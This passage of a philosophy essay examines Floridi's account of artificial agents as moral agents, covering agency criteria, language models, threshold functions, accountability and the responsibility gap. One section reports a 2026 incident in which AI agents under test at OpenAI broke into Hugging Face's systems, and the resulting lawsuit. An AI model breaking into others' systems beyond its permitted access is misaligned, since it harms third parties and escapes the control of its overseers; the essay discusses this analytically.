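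Floridi also notes that if an agent stores its transition rules as part of its internal state, and we can observe them at the chosen level, then adaptability "may follow from the other two conditions". MENACE with its boxes open seems to be such an agent, since its beads store the odds by which it plays and its games change the beads. Yet Floridi says that MENACE is not adaptable when its boxes are open. His account would be better if he kept the remark and gave up that verdict.

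Adaptability would then mean that interactions cause lasting changes in whatever governs a system's later responses, and someone who looked inside the system could confirm this. Figà-Talamanca already reads the criteria in roughly this way, as internal properties that make something an agent regardless of how we interpret it. The revised criterion would still need to distinguish a lasting change in a rule from an ordinary change of state. A thermostat that stores its last reading shouldn't count as having learnt something, but the difference between storing information and learning is a matter of degree.

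### Language models

A language model takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. In an ordinary chat service, the weights do not change during use. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) describes such models as a new form of agency but does not apply the three criteria one by one, so the verdicts below are inferences from Floridi's definitions.

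Language models are clearly interactive, since they take text in and send text out. Whether they are autonomous is less clear. Between messages, a model with no other software attached does nothing. If we record only messages and replies, each reply is a response to a message, so the model has no internal transitions. If we record the intermediate steps too, we may find long stretches of work that the user never sees and that continue without further input. A developer can also connect the model to a timer and other programs, so that it starts work when nobody has sent a message. The combined system is autonomous if we count the timer as part of it, but if we count the timer as part of the environment, its signal is another input.

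If we instead take autonomy to mean unpredictability, as Floridi seems to do with MENACE, whether a language model is autonomous depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, notes that a model with a temperature of zero always gives the same output for the same prompt. Raising the temperature would make it autonomous in this sense. That is a good reason not to define autonomy this way, because making a model's replies more random does not make it more independent.

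Adaptability is harder to assess. Suppose a user tells a model with fixed weights to answer in French, and it does so for the rest of the conversation. If we count only each new question as the input, the instruction seems to have changed the rule the model follows. But a chat model normally receives the earlier messages along with each new question. If we count all this text as the input, the model has applied one fixed rule to a longer input. Porter reports that models revise their answers to moral dilemmas when they get new information, and takes this as support for a form of free will. These revisions do not show adaptability in the strict sense, because a fixed rule can also give different answers to different prompts.

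When the user starts a new conversation, the model no longer has the earlier messages and answers in English again. However many conversations we observe, earlier ones have no effect on later ones. In this respect the model resembles MENACE with its beads glued down after a thousand games. MENACE would still play well because of those games, but it would no longer learn.

Now suppose the service saves notes about each user and adds them to later prompts. Over several weeks, what a user has said earlier will change the answer she gets to the same question. At a level that records only her messages and the replies, the service is adaptable, like MENACE in a tournament. On Floridi's account, it would not be adaptable at a level that also records the notes, since the model would then be applying a fixed rule to her question and the notes together. On the revised account, it would still be adaptable,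 because her conversations have left a lasting record that affects later answers. The model inside the service has not changed, so the adaptable system is the service as a whole, including the notes.

Continued training fits the definition best. If a developer regularly retrains a model on its conversations with users, those interactions change the model's weights and so how it responds to everyone. But someone has to decide which conversations to use and how to score them, so we might ascribe the learning to the whole training process, including the developer's staff. MENACE also needs an operator to move its beads, but the operator only follows instructions, while a developer can change the instructions at any time.

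### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and inspect them. If a company publishes a model's weights at noon, a copy already running in a hospital will give the same replies that afternoon as it gave that morning. If the copy was the source of a wrong in the morning, it is hard to believe that it could not be the source of the same wrong in the afternoon. Yet Floridi's reasoning about open and closed software might seem to imply that publication would turn the model from an agent into a mere program.

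On Floridi's account, publishing a model's weights wouldn't clearly change whether it counts as adaptable, because a system stops being adaptable only when we can observe the part of it that learning alters. If the weights are fixed, only the text changes during a conversation, and the user can already see it. In a service with memory, the notes also change, and they stay private even if the weights are published. If the model is still being trained, the published weights show its state on a single day. An observer would also need the training method and the data to see its learning as the work of a fixed rule.

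Having the weights is also different from understanding them. Each bead in a MENACE matchbox stands for a particular square, but a single weight in a language model has no such obvious meaning. A researcher who has all the weights can calculate what the model will do but may be unable to explain it in terms a user would recognise. Floridi doesn't settle whether access or understanding is what matters. In his discussion of MENACE, seeing the code is enough to remove adaptability. When he discusses Deep Blue, he takes the programmers' inability to explain its play as a sign of its independence, although they presumably had all the code.

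Publishing a model's weights gives people another level at which to describe the model, but they don't have to use it. An engineer looking for a fault may need the weights, but an investigator who wants to know whether the model gives worse advice after long conversations should record conversations, even if the weights are public.

### Agency without intelligence

In his 2023 editorial, Floridi says that language models do not think, reason or understand. They process the form of texts statistically and produce results that people reach by understanding what the texts mean. He concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence", because a system can now act successfully without understanding anything. He contrasts this agency with that of a sea wave, which makes a difference but cannot "learn" to make a different or better one.

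As in the earlier contrast between agents and earthquakes, the distinction depends on adaptability. Floridi's main evidence that language models learn is that ChatGPT's developers improved its replies with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. This shows that the model was adaptable during training, but not that a released copy with fixed weights is adaptable, so on the strict definition such a copy might not be an agent.

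Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's 2023 book on AI, explains his view that artificial agents succeed partly because people have made the world more digital and so easier for them to act in. A dishwasher similarly succeeds because it works inside an enclosed space that suits its machinery, although it does not wash dishes as a person would. A machine's success is therefore weak evidence that it is adaptable, because people may have done most of the adapting.

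Several philosophers doubt that language models are agents. Wong (2025) complains that writers in this field, including Floridi in his 2023 editorial, assume that artificial systems can act. This is a fair criticism of the editorial, which gives no argument on the point, but less fair of the 2004 paper, which offered criteria for agency. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier rejects Floridi's claim that language models have no intelligence, and also questions whether they are agents. She proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes language models as automata and warns of dangers in the idea of agency without intelligence.

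*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) holds that agency is central to the development of intelligence in both natural and artificial systems. This is compatible with Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence, since agency might help intelligence to develop and still exist without it.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes giving each system a profile rather than classifying it as an agent or not. The profile has five dimensions: how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and how far it can act for reasons. This suits language models better than a yes-or-no test, because the same model can score differently depending on whether it only answers questions or also has access to a hospital's pumps. Floridi mentions "degrees" of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability when he introduces H and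 W, but never says what degree of each an agent needs.

In the 2023 editorial, Floridi cites the 2004 paper when he writes about artificial agency, but he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that artificial agents can be moral agents. He gives human beings the role of "shepherds of AI systems", which they could have whether or not those systems are moral agents. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's undated announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as acting effectively and with significant consequences but without understanding or intention. That comes close to mindless morality, but significant consequences aren't enough to make something a moral agent, since floods have them too. Floridi makes the moral claim itself in an earlier book, *The Ethics of Information*, where he calls artificial agents "legitimate sources of moral and immoral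 actions".

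## When an agent's actions count as moral

A program can be an agent without being a moral agent. MENACE, the matchbox machine that plays noughts and crosses, counted as an agent when someone watched a whole tournament, but it did nobody any good or harm. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines an action as morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such action.

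Because the definition uses the word "can", the dosing program was already a moral agent before the patient died, provided it was able to kill a patient. A program that cured everybody would also be a moral agent. The definition settles only which actions are open to moral judgement, not how to judge them, so people who judge by results and people who judge by intentions can both accept it.

The 2004 criterion for morally qualifiable actions doesn't explain what good and evil are, and a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) complains that it applies "regardless of who actually decides" this. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, adds that actions cause good by decreasing "metaphysical entropy" and evil by increasing it, where the term roughly means the destruction or impoverishment of informational entities. This is more definite but harder to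 accept, since deleting a file might then be morally qualifiable even if nobody wanted the file. Readers who reject the addition can keep the 2004 wording and rely on clearer evils, such as a patient's death.

### Which one is the machine?

Floridi applies the definition to H and W, the human and the artificial agent on the hospital ward. While they are only recording data and adjusting the temperature, he says we cannot yet tell whether they are moral agents. That is odd, since the definition asks what they are capable of and not what they have done. Once H has killed the patient and W has cured her, he counts both as moral agents, since each could have acted differently and neither was just following orders. Only then does he ask which one is the human. (If the initials stand for "human" and "webbot", the human is the killer.)

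Set out in full, the argument he asks readers to accept is:

1. H and W are both agents.
2. Killing a patient and curing her are morally qualifiable actions.
3. Any agent capable of morally qualifiable action is a moral agent.
4. So H and W are both moral agents.
5. One of them is artificial, so some artificial agents are moral agents.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on the guessing game, which Floridi calls a "Turing-like test". Someone who noticed W's power cable would reach the same conclusion by the same steps. And a person who couldn't tell H from W could still deny that both are moral agents by rejecting step 3.

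### Thresholds and tolerances

H and W are both moral agents on this theory, although one did evil and the other did good. The theory uses a threshold function to judge whether an agent is good or evil. The function takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a limit, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if it never lets the function's value exceed the tolerance.

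One of Floridi's examples is the futuristic hospital thermostat, which monitors patients' well-being and can revise its own criteria. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. He gives no figures, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the staff score well-being from 0 to 1 in two respects, comfort and sleep. The desired scores are (0.8, 0.9) and the actual scores are (0.7, 0.6), so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3. The usual formula for distance gives:

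√(0.1² + 0.3²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

The thermostat is good if the tolerance is 0.35 and bad if it is 0.25, although it does the same things to the same patients in both cases.

The result also depends on the choice of function. Floridi specifies only a distance in a space with finitely many dimensions, which can be measured in several ways. If we add the two gaps, we get 0.4, and the thermostat fails even at a tolerance of 0.35. Distance also ignores direction. A thermostat that raised both scores to a perfect 1 would be about 0.22 from the target, so it would count as bad at a tolerance of 0.2. Designers could fix this by counting only shortfalls.

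A harder problem is that patients' well-being depends on much more than the heating. If an infection spreads through the ward and everyone sleeps badly, the distance grows even if the thermostat has done nothing wrong. Floridi requires the thermostat's output to keep the patients within the tolerance, but the function measures only the patients' condition. To judge the thermostat fairly, we would also need to estimate how they would have fared with a different one.

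For an email filter, the threshold function is the percentage of messages it handles wrongly, either by blocking wanted mail or letting junk through. If a filter gets 12 of 1,000 messages wrong, its error rate is 1.2%, so it is good at a tolerance of 2% and bad at 1%. Blocking a message about a biopsy counts the same as letting an advertisement through, unless somebody weights the errors.

Floridi finds a moral threshold even for MENACE, though he admits this takes "a little contrivance". He imagines a computer game that uses something like MENACE as the opponent. If the software still loses after a reasonable time to learn, players will win too easily, the game may sell badly, and players may think they are better than they are. He therefore limits how many games the software may need before it stops losing for good. If the limit is 200, software that needs 150 games counts as ethical and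 software that needs 250 counts as unethical. It would be more natural to call the second a poor product. Deceiving players about their ability might be wrong, but the wrong would be the deception, not losing at noughts and crosses.

Floridi thinks that thresholds for moral agents in general are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some form of consensus. He mentions the standards people expect of organisations, such as honesty and equal opportunity, which nobody has yet quantified.

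### One violation or too many?

According to the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil "if some action violates it". By this rule, the email filter with 12 errors is evil if every wrongly handled message violates the threshold, however low its error rate. Floridi considers this strict standard but thinks a percentage is more realistic because the filter keeps adapting.

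We could reconcile the two by saying that an action violates the threshold only if it pushes the error rate above the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and two filters each block the same important letter. The first had made 12 errors in 1,000 messages, so its rate rises to about 1.3%, which isn't a violation. The second had made 20, so its rate rises to about 2.1% and it becomes evil. On this reading, whether blocking the letter violates the threshold depends on the filter's record, even though the harm to the recipient is the same.

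The definition also requires that the value never exceed the tolerance. A filter that gets its first message wrong has an error rate of 100% at that point, so it fails immediately. The MENACE example avoids this problem by allowing for a learning period, and a filter would need one too.

Floridi and Sanders had used a different rule in their 2001 paper, where only actions are evil in the primary sense. An agent is evil derivatively, if the "preponderance" of its actions or intentional states is evil. They recognised that this requires either counting over a limited period or predicting future conduct. If preponderance means a majority, a filter that got 400 out of 1,000 messages wrong would not be evil. In his 2013 summary, Floridi instead calls an agent evil "insofar as" its actions violate the threshold, which may allow for degrees of evil.

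These differences don't affect which things are moral agents, because a moral agent only needs to be capable of good or evil. But they leave it unclear what makes a moral agent good or evil. The strict rule seems too harsh on people, since nearly everyone has done something wrong. A percentage can be too lenient about grave harms. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the dosing program would be a good agent even if it treated 10,000 patients and wrongly killed one.

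A defender could reply that the killing was still an evil action, committed by an agent that was good overall. That is coherent, and people say similar things about each other. But the theory then needs separate verdicts for actions and agents, and a rule that connects them. Choosing that rule is a moral decision, and we can't derive it from a threshold function.

### From moral effect to moral agent

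Step 3 of the argument about H and W goes from what an agent can cause to what kind of agent it is. Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a case that tests this step. A care home uses lifting robots that adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard and fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. If the robot meets the three criteria for agency, it is a moral agent by Floridi's definition. Porter accepts that such systems can cause morally significant harm without human intervention, but denies that today's systems are moral agents.

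Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, argue that institutions and machines can take in data, adapt to new conditions and have moral consequences without acting in the strict sense. For example, a hiring program's decisions may matter morally even though the program does not understand justice. They conclude that a machine can play a moral role without being a moral agent. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, proposes the term "moral factors" for things with moral implications.

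Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think the machine isn't a moral agent because it lacks a mind, but there is reason to doubt the step from moral effects to moral agency even if we leave minds aside. Some terms for agents require only an effect, while others require that the agent take part in a practice. A factory that fouls a river is a polluter simply because it fouls the river. A beaver whose dam floods a farm has an economic effect, but it isn't an economic agent, because it doesn't buy, sell or produce anything for exchange. Floridi and Sanders's definition assumes without argument that "moral agent" works like "polluter", while their critics think it works like "economic agent".

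Floridi defends the step by separating the task of identifying the source of a moral action from the task of evaluating that source. Once an agent's actions are morally qualifiable, he says, it is unclear what more the agent could need to count as a moral agent. He suspects that people who ask for more really want to know whether they can hold the agent responsible, which is a matter of evaluation.

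This is a good answer to the objection that the lifting robot cannot be a moral agent because blaming it would be silly. It is less effective against Brey's alternative. Someone who calls the robot a moral factor can identify it as the source of Tom's injuries without evaluating it. They would still disagree with Floridi about whether being the source is enough to make it a moral agent.

Floridi seems at one point to distinguish between being a moral agent and performing actions that have moral impact. He is replying to the idea that an artificial agent is not a moral agent if we can trace its behaviour to its designer. By that reasoning, he says, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents, "but only agents whose actions have moral impact". This is a fair reply. But by his own definition, an agent whose actions can have moral impact is already a moral agent, so the contrast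 makes sense only if moral agency requires something more. Since he is spelling out a consequence of his opponents' view, he may just be using their terms.

### Who sets the standard?

Floridi says that people use ethical judgement to set how much discomfort the thermostat tolerates, and the abstract of Floridi and Sanders's 2001 paper likewise describes their formal measure as encapsulating human value judgements. The morality can therefore seem to belong to the people and not to the machine. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* includes the suggestion that we interpret such machines as "morally sensitive autonomous tools", whose morality lies entirely in our eyes and hands.

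Identifying a moral agent is different from evaluating one. In the worked example, the thermostat is a moral agent whether the tolerance is 0.25 or 0.35. The tolerance only affects whether the thermostat is judged good or bad, so the thermostat can still be a moral agent even though people choose it. People also answer to standards they didn't set, as drivers do to speed limits. Letting agents set their own standards would be worse, because a bad thermostat could then become good by raising its tolerance.

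Himma argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that we evaluate a moral agent's behaviour by moral standards because those standards should guide that behaviour. A driver, for example, can read the speed limit and slow down because of it. A threshold function only evaluates behaviour. It could assess a thermostat with fixed rules in the same way, even though that thermostat isn't an agent.

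An engineer could build the tolerance into the machine, so that it changes the heating whenever the distance approaches 0.25. The standard would then guide the machine's behaviour in one sense, but this would not satisfy Himma, who also requires moral understanding.

We can't keep human values out of the first task either. Floridi calls the thermostat morally charged because the level of abstraction includes the patients' well-being. At a level that includes only the temperature, the thermostat still heats the ward, but its actions don't count as good or evil. Someone has to decide that well-being belongs in the description before they can identify the thermostat as a moral agent.

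The theory of metaphysical entropy might make this less arbitrary. If evil is damage to informational entities, an action is evil whether or not anyone has chosen to record the damage, and people decide only how much damage to tolerate. Those who reject the theory need another account of good and evil before using the definition to identify moral agents.

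## Accountability without responsibility

Nobody would put the dosing program on trial. Scolding it would make no sense, and it could not feel ashamed. Floridi considers four objections to calling such a program a moral agent: it has no goals, no intentional states, no freedom and no responsibility for what it does. He thinks only the last has real strength. It runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must be something that could, at least in principle, deserve praise or blame.
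2. Artificial agents could not deserve either.
3. So artificial agents are not moral agents.

Floridi accepts the second premise and rejects the first. He first distinguishes two reasons for not blaming someone. Suppose a nurse injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial. Blaming her would be unfair because she lacked information she needed. Blaming the dosing program would be what Floridi calls "conceptually improper", because a program is not the kind of thing that can be blamed. The objection is that blaming artificial agents is improper, so showing that they had all the information and options they needed does not answer it.

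### Finding the source and assigning the blame

An agent is accountable for something, in Floridi's sense, if it is the source of it and the thing is morally good or evil. To be responsible as well, the agent must have had the right intentional states. Accountability is therefore necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. With these definitions, he replies to the objection in five steps:

1. Finding the source of an evil is one task, and judging whether that source deserves blame is another.
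2. An opponent can accept this and still say that the first task is empty without the second, so that "moral agent" might as well mean "responsible moral agent".
3. That would be right only if all moral evaluation came down to assigning responsibility.
4. Much moral evaluation does not assign responsibility.
5. So there is a use for identifying moral agents that are not responsible.

Floridi calls the assumption in step 3 a "juridical fallacy", presumably because it treats ethics as consisting entirely of verdicts. Step 4 is easy to accept, since people call a famine terrible or a custom cruel without blaming anybody. But these judgements are about events and customs, and Floridi needs cases in which people evaluate an agent, ideally one that, like the dosing program in his view, could never be responsible. He offers three examples.

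### Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

Parents tell small children that biting is wrong well before they hold them responsible for it. Floridi takes this to show that we morally evaluate agents who are not responsible. (He confusingly adds that children are "not yet subject to the process of moral evaluation", by which he must mean evaluation as responsible agents.) He is right about what parents do, but they start only when the child can begin to understand them, and they expect more of the child each year. Nobody tells a two-month-old baby that scratching is wrong, although the scratches hurt. This timing is awkward for Floridi because it is what we would expect if moral evaluation depended on understanding, as the standard view holds.

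Floridi foresees part of this problem and allows that someone might treat children as an exception because they will become responsible later. A defender could add that parents are partly just training their children, as developers train programs. But training doesn't require moral evaluation, since a gardener can train a vine along a wall without thinking worse of it when it grows the wrong way.

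Search-and-rescue dogs are a better example of accountability without responsibility because they will never become responsible. Floridi says that a dog that finds a missing walker is only playing a game, but is still the source of a morally good action and therefore a moral agent. He sets aside the treats and praise the dog gets, which show only that people are grateful.

The dog follows the scent, chooses a route and keeps going. But it would play the same game just as happily if a dictator's soldiers used it to hunt escaped prisoners, and its action would then be evil instead of good only because of who had sent it out. Floridi can accept this, since he defines moral action by what it can cause. But the example gives someone who doubts that definition no new reason to believe it. They could call the dog a moral factor, in Brey's term, instead of a moral agent.

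Even if the dog is a moral agent, it may be a poor comparison for machines. Balogh (2019) argues that a dog can be a "node of moral responsibility" in a network of moral agents but a robot cannot. His reason is that dogs have dispositions that precede human intervention, while people engineer a machine's behaviour. Floridi, however, thinks dogs have no moral responsibility. Balogh also overstates the contrast, since breeders have shaped dogs for thousands of years and no engineer wrote the rule that led the dosing program to raise the dose.

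Floridi's last example is Oedipus, who in Greek legend tries to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but does both without knowing who they are. Floridi calls him a moral agent without responsibility. But Oedipus has beliefs, intentions and a conscience, and we excuse him because of his ignorance. As with the nurse and the mislabelled vial, blaming him would be unfair rather than improper, and Floridi himself says that unfairness is irrelevant to the objection. Someone who holds the standard view can agree that Oedipus is a moral agent, because he has all the capacities it requires.

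The legend of Oedipus shows that being the source of an evil can matter even when there is no blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret. Oedipus blinds himself when he finds out what he has done. The dosing program can't look back on the patient's death in this way, so the example is much weaker when we apply it to machines.

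Floridi also calls Oedipus the only source of the evil. This is doubtful, because Oedipus didn't recognise his parents as a result of their abandoning him as a baby.

The rescue dog is therefore Floridi's only example of an agent that could never be responsible, and whether it is a moral agent is the point in dispute. His distinction between source and blame doesn't depend on the examples, though. A coroner who asks how someone died and a judge who asks whether anyone is guilty are clearly asking different questions. But Floridi has not shown that whatever the coroner identifies as the cause should be called a "moral agent".

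### What "accountable" means here

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* explicitly separates the morality of agents from their responsibility, so under the theory a machine can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. Floridi later applies the distinction to HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He says that if HAL meets the conditions for agency, it is accountable but not responsible.

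The word "accountable" causes some of the confusion. In ordinary English, accountable people have to answer for what they have done, but Floridi's accountable agents need not answer to anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum and Kuflik treat accountability, or answerability, as a crucial aspect of responsibility.

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma ties accountability to praise and censure, so his "accountable" means roughly what Floridi means by "responsible". Himma denies that an unconscious program can be accountable and Floridi says it can, but they may disagree only about whether to call the program a moral agent.

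The theory also doesn't excuse the people who make artificial agents. Floridi says we still need the concept of responsibility, especially for those who create such agents, and he describes their role as a kind of stewardship. But his definitions make it harder than it should be to hold people responsible. If accountability is necessary for responsibility, the manager who bought the dosing program can be responsible for the patient's death only if she was a source of it. If the program was the only source, she could be responsible for a reckless purchase but never for the death, even if she had ignored clear warnings. It would be better to say that a death can have several sources, so that identifying the program as one of them leaves open how many people were also involved.

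### Sanctions for programs

Floridi suggests that when an artificial agent causes evil, we should deal with it directly, and not only look for its creator. He starts from the ways in which societies censure people, which range from mild disapproval through isolation to capital punishment, and proposes three counterparts:

- monitoring and modification, which he also calls maintenance
- removal to a disconnected part of the digital environment
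- deletion without a backup

The hospital could record everything the dosing program does and adjust its rules, disconnect it from the pumps and test it on old data, or erase it. Floridi thinks that codes of conduct could also apply to programs. The 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, includes 16 imperatives on ethical behaviour. He finds that they make sense for artificial agents, except perhaps the duty to improve public understanding of computing. He also suggests that it may be time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents.

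These sanctions are much like what a manufacturer does with a faulty product. A car maker that finds a brake fault inspects and repairs the cars, keeps them off the road in the meantime, and scraps any it can't fix. Floridi compares the sanctions to anti-virus software, which offers to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. But an infected document isn't an agent by his criteria, so these measures don't depend on treating something as an agent.

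Floridi agrees that this is not punishment. He says that re-engineering a program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river. Punishment normally conveys to wrongdoers that they did wrong, and it may deter them and others from doing the same again. Deleting the dosing program conveys nothing to it, and would not deter other programs unless their developers used the case in training.

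The sanctions suit an agent better than a product in one respect. A car recall usually covers every car of the same design, because the fault is in the design. The dosing program developed its rule from the patients on one ward, so copies in other hospitals may be safe. The hospital has to examine the history of this particular copy, much as a school disciplines the pupil who hit somebody and not her twin. This difference is limited, though, because a mechanic who replaces one car's worn tyres is also dealing with that car's history, and nobody thinks the car is an agent.

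Suppose the hospital restores a backup from March, before the program developed the fatal rule. It hardly matters whether the hospital has modified the program or deleted it and installed another, as long as the doses are safe from now on, though the corresponding question about a human being would matter enormously. The hospital should still keep a copy of the program as it was when the patient died, because it is evidence of when the rule changed and who could have noticed.

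### The responsibility gap

After the hospital has dealt with the program, the patient's family may still want to know who was to blame. Floridi's theory allows that nobody was. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, published in 2004, the same year as Floridi and Sanders's paper.

Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know enough about how it will behave and can influence it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator is responsible for an accident if she ignored the instructions, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine failed in normal use. But when a machine learns as it works, neither of them may be able to predict or control what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame either, and there is no point in blaming the machine. Matthias thinks we must either stop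 using such machines or face cases where nobody is responsible for what they do.

Floridi's theory does not fill this gap. He presents the accountability of artificial agents as a solution when it is hard to find a human who is responsible for a piece of software. But if the family asks who is to blame, telling them that the program was the source of the evil does not answer their question.

Floridi might say that they are asking the wrong question. He counts it as an advantage of his view that it makes us "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost". He has a point, since a hospital under pressure to name a culprit may pick the nurse who happened to be on duty, and it has less reason to blame her if an inquiry can identify the program as the source. But the same finding could help a manufacturer that had skipped its safety tests avoid blame. Johnson and Miller's worry about losing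 sight of the people behind a system is most serious in such cases.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf doubt that designers ever stop being responsible for the agents they build. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they assign the designer "full responsibility" for a program that cannot modify the table controlling it, and "strong moral responsibility" for one that can rewrite the whole table. The change from "full" to "strong" suggests that the designer's share may shrink a little, but not enough to excuse them.

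A case where everyone has been careful is a harder test. Suppose trials show that the dosing program reduces deaths from ten per thousand patients to four. The designers publish the results, the hospital monitors the program closely, and the patients agree to its use. A rule the program learned, which nobody could have foreseen, then causes one of the four deaths. It would be harsh to blame designers whose work saves six lives per thousand patients. But they still have duties to the family, such as explaining what happened and making sure it does not happen again.

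Grodzinsky and colleagues are right that designers remain responsible, if being responsible includes having such duties. Matthias is also right that sometimes nobody is responsible in the sense of deserving blame. There may be fewer of these cases than his argument suggests, because people are often less careful than the ward was. If the ward had stopped checking the pump, for example, someone would have deserved blame.

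### Sharing responsibility

One way to reduce the gap is to decide in advance who must answer for a system. A hospital could appoint a doctor for each program, with the authority to switch it off and a duty to explain its mistakes. If a patient died, she might not deserve blame, but the family could ask her for an explanation. This is accountability in the sense of answerability, which Nissenbaum and Kuflik emphasise.

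Another option is to make somebody pay. The law sometimes requires people or companies to compensate those they harm even if they were not at fault, a rule called strict liability. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Strict liability would help the family and give manufacturers a reason to be careful. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing liability with responsibility, and a company that pays because the law requires it to does not admit wrongdoing by paying.

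In his later work on distributed morality, Floridi calls an action distributed when it is good or evil as a whole but results from many small interactions that are morally neutral by themselves. Suppose the hospital's monitors start to report heart rates every ten seconds instead of every five, the pharmacy switches to a sedative that acts slightly faster, and the dosing program learns to raise doses a little sooner. Each change would be harmless alone, but together they kill someone. If we look only for a person who did something wrong, we may find nobody.

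In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Floridi proposes that, by default, every agent in the network that causally contributed to such an outcome should bear full responsibility for it, regardless of intent. He takes the idea of responsibility without fault from strict liability. He also borrows from back-propagation, which passes information about an error back through a network so that each part can be corrected, and from the logic of common knowledge, in which everyone knows a rule and knows that the others know it. If ten people contribute to a harm, each is fully responsible, rather than one-tenth responsible, so nobody can reduce their responsibility by involving more people.

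This is a sensible way to make the members of a network more careful, but it closes the gap partly by changing what "responsibility" means. In his account of artificial agents, Floridi said that responsibility requires the right intentional states. Faultless responsibility doesn't require them, and since he allows some of the agents in a network to be programs, the proposal, read literally, makes the dosing program responsible too. He can avoid contradicting himself by treating these as two kinds of responsibility. But Matthias was worried about fair blame, and faultless responsibility doesn't involve blame.

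The proposal could also be harsh. A technician who changed the monitors' settings on her manager's instructions would by default be fully responsible for the death. Floridi allows exceptions, but the obvious grounds for one are that she could not have known what would happen or could not have prevented it. These same considerations about control led Matthias to the responsibility gap.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

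In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had to answer for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), and the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI", a description Altman rejects. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 parties the state has yet to name, and no court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case. OpenAI said it had strengthened the safeguards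 on its research systems and, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports, restricted access to the research model involved.

The measures OpenAI took resemble the modification and isolation that Floridi recommends. If the agents also met his three criteria, they were accountable, in his sense, for the intrusion. Whether they met them depends partly on whether their experience during the test changed how they behaved afterwards. Being accountable means slightly more than being a cause, because weaknesses in the test environment also helped cause the intrusion but were not agents. Calling the agents accountable also classes the intrusion as an evil and not just a malfunction. But it is hard to see what practical difference either point would have made. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to restrict a model that had merely caused the harm,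 and California would have had the same reasons to sue the company.

Calling AI agents accountable may even do some damage. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), ethicists say that companies evade accountability when they describe an AI as making its own choices. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools makes a similar complaint and points out that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Floridi's theory doesn't give companies this excuse, because OpenAI is no less responsible if its agents are accountable. But most people don't use "accountable" as he does, and if they hear that the agents were accountable, they may well conclude that the company is less responsible.

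The term would be most useful when everyone involved had taken proper care. An inquiry could then say that an evil had occurred and identify its source without wrongly blaming anyone. But even without the term, it could say that the program had caused a terrible death for which nobody was to blame.

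## Whether moral agency requires a mind

Floridi answers the objections from goals, intentional states and freedom much more briefly than the objection from responsibility. (Intentional states are states about something, such as a belief about a patient or a wish that she recover.) He doesn't reply separately to the objection from consciousness, but remarks that the same answer holds for any objection that appeals to "special internal states". Defenders of the standard view find these objections much stronger than he does.

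### Goals

Floridi replies that programs can pursue and revise goals. The human (H) and the machine (W) in his hospital ward example could both have goals, so he concludes that having goals cannot distinguish people from artificial agents.

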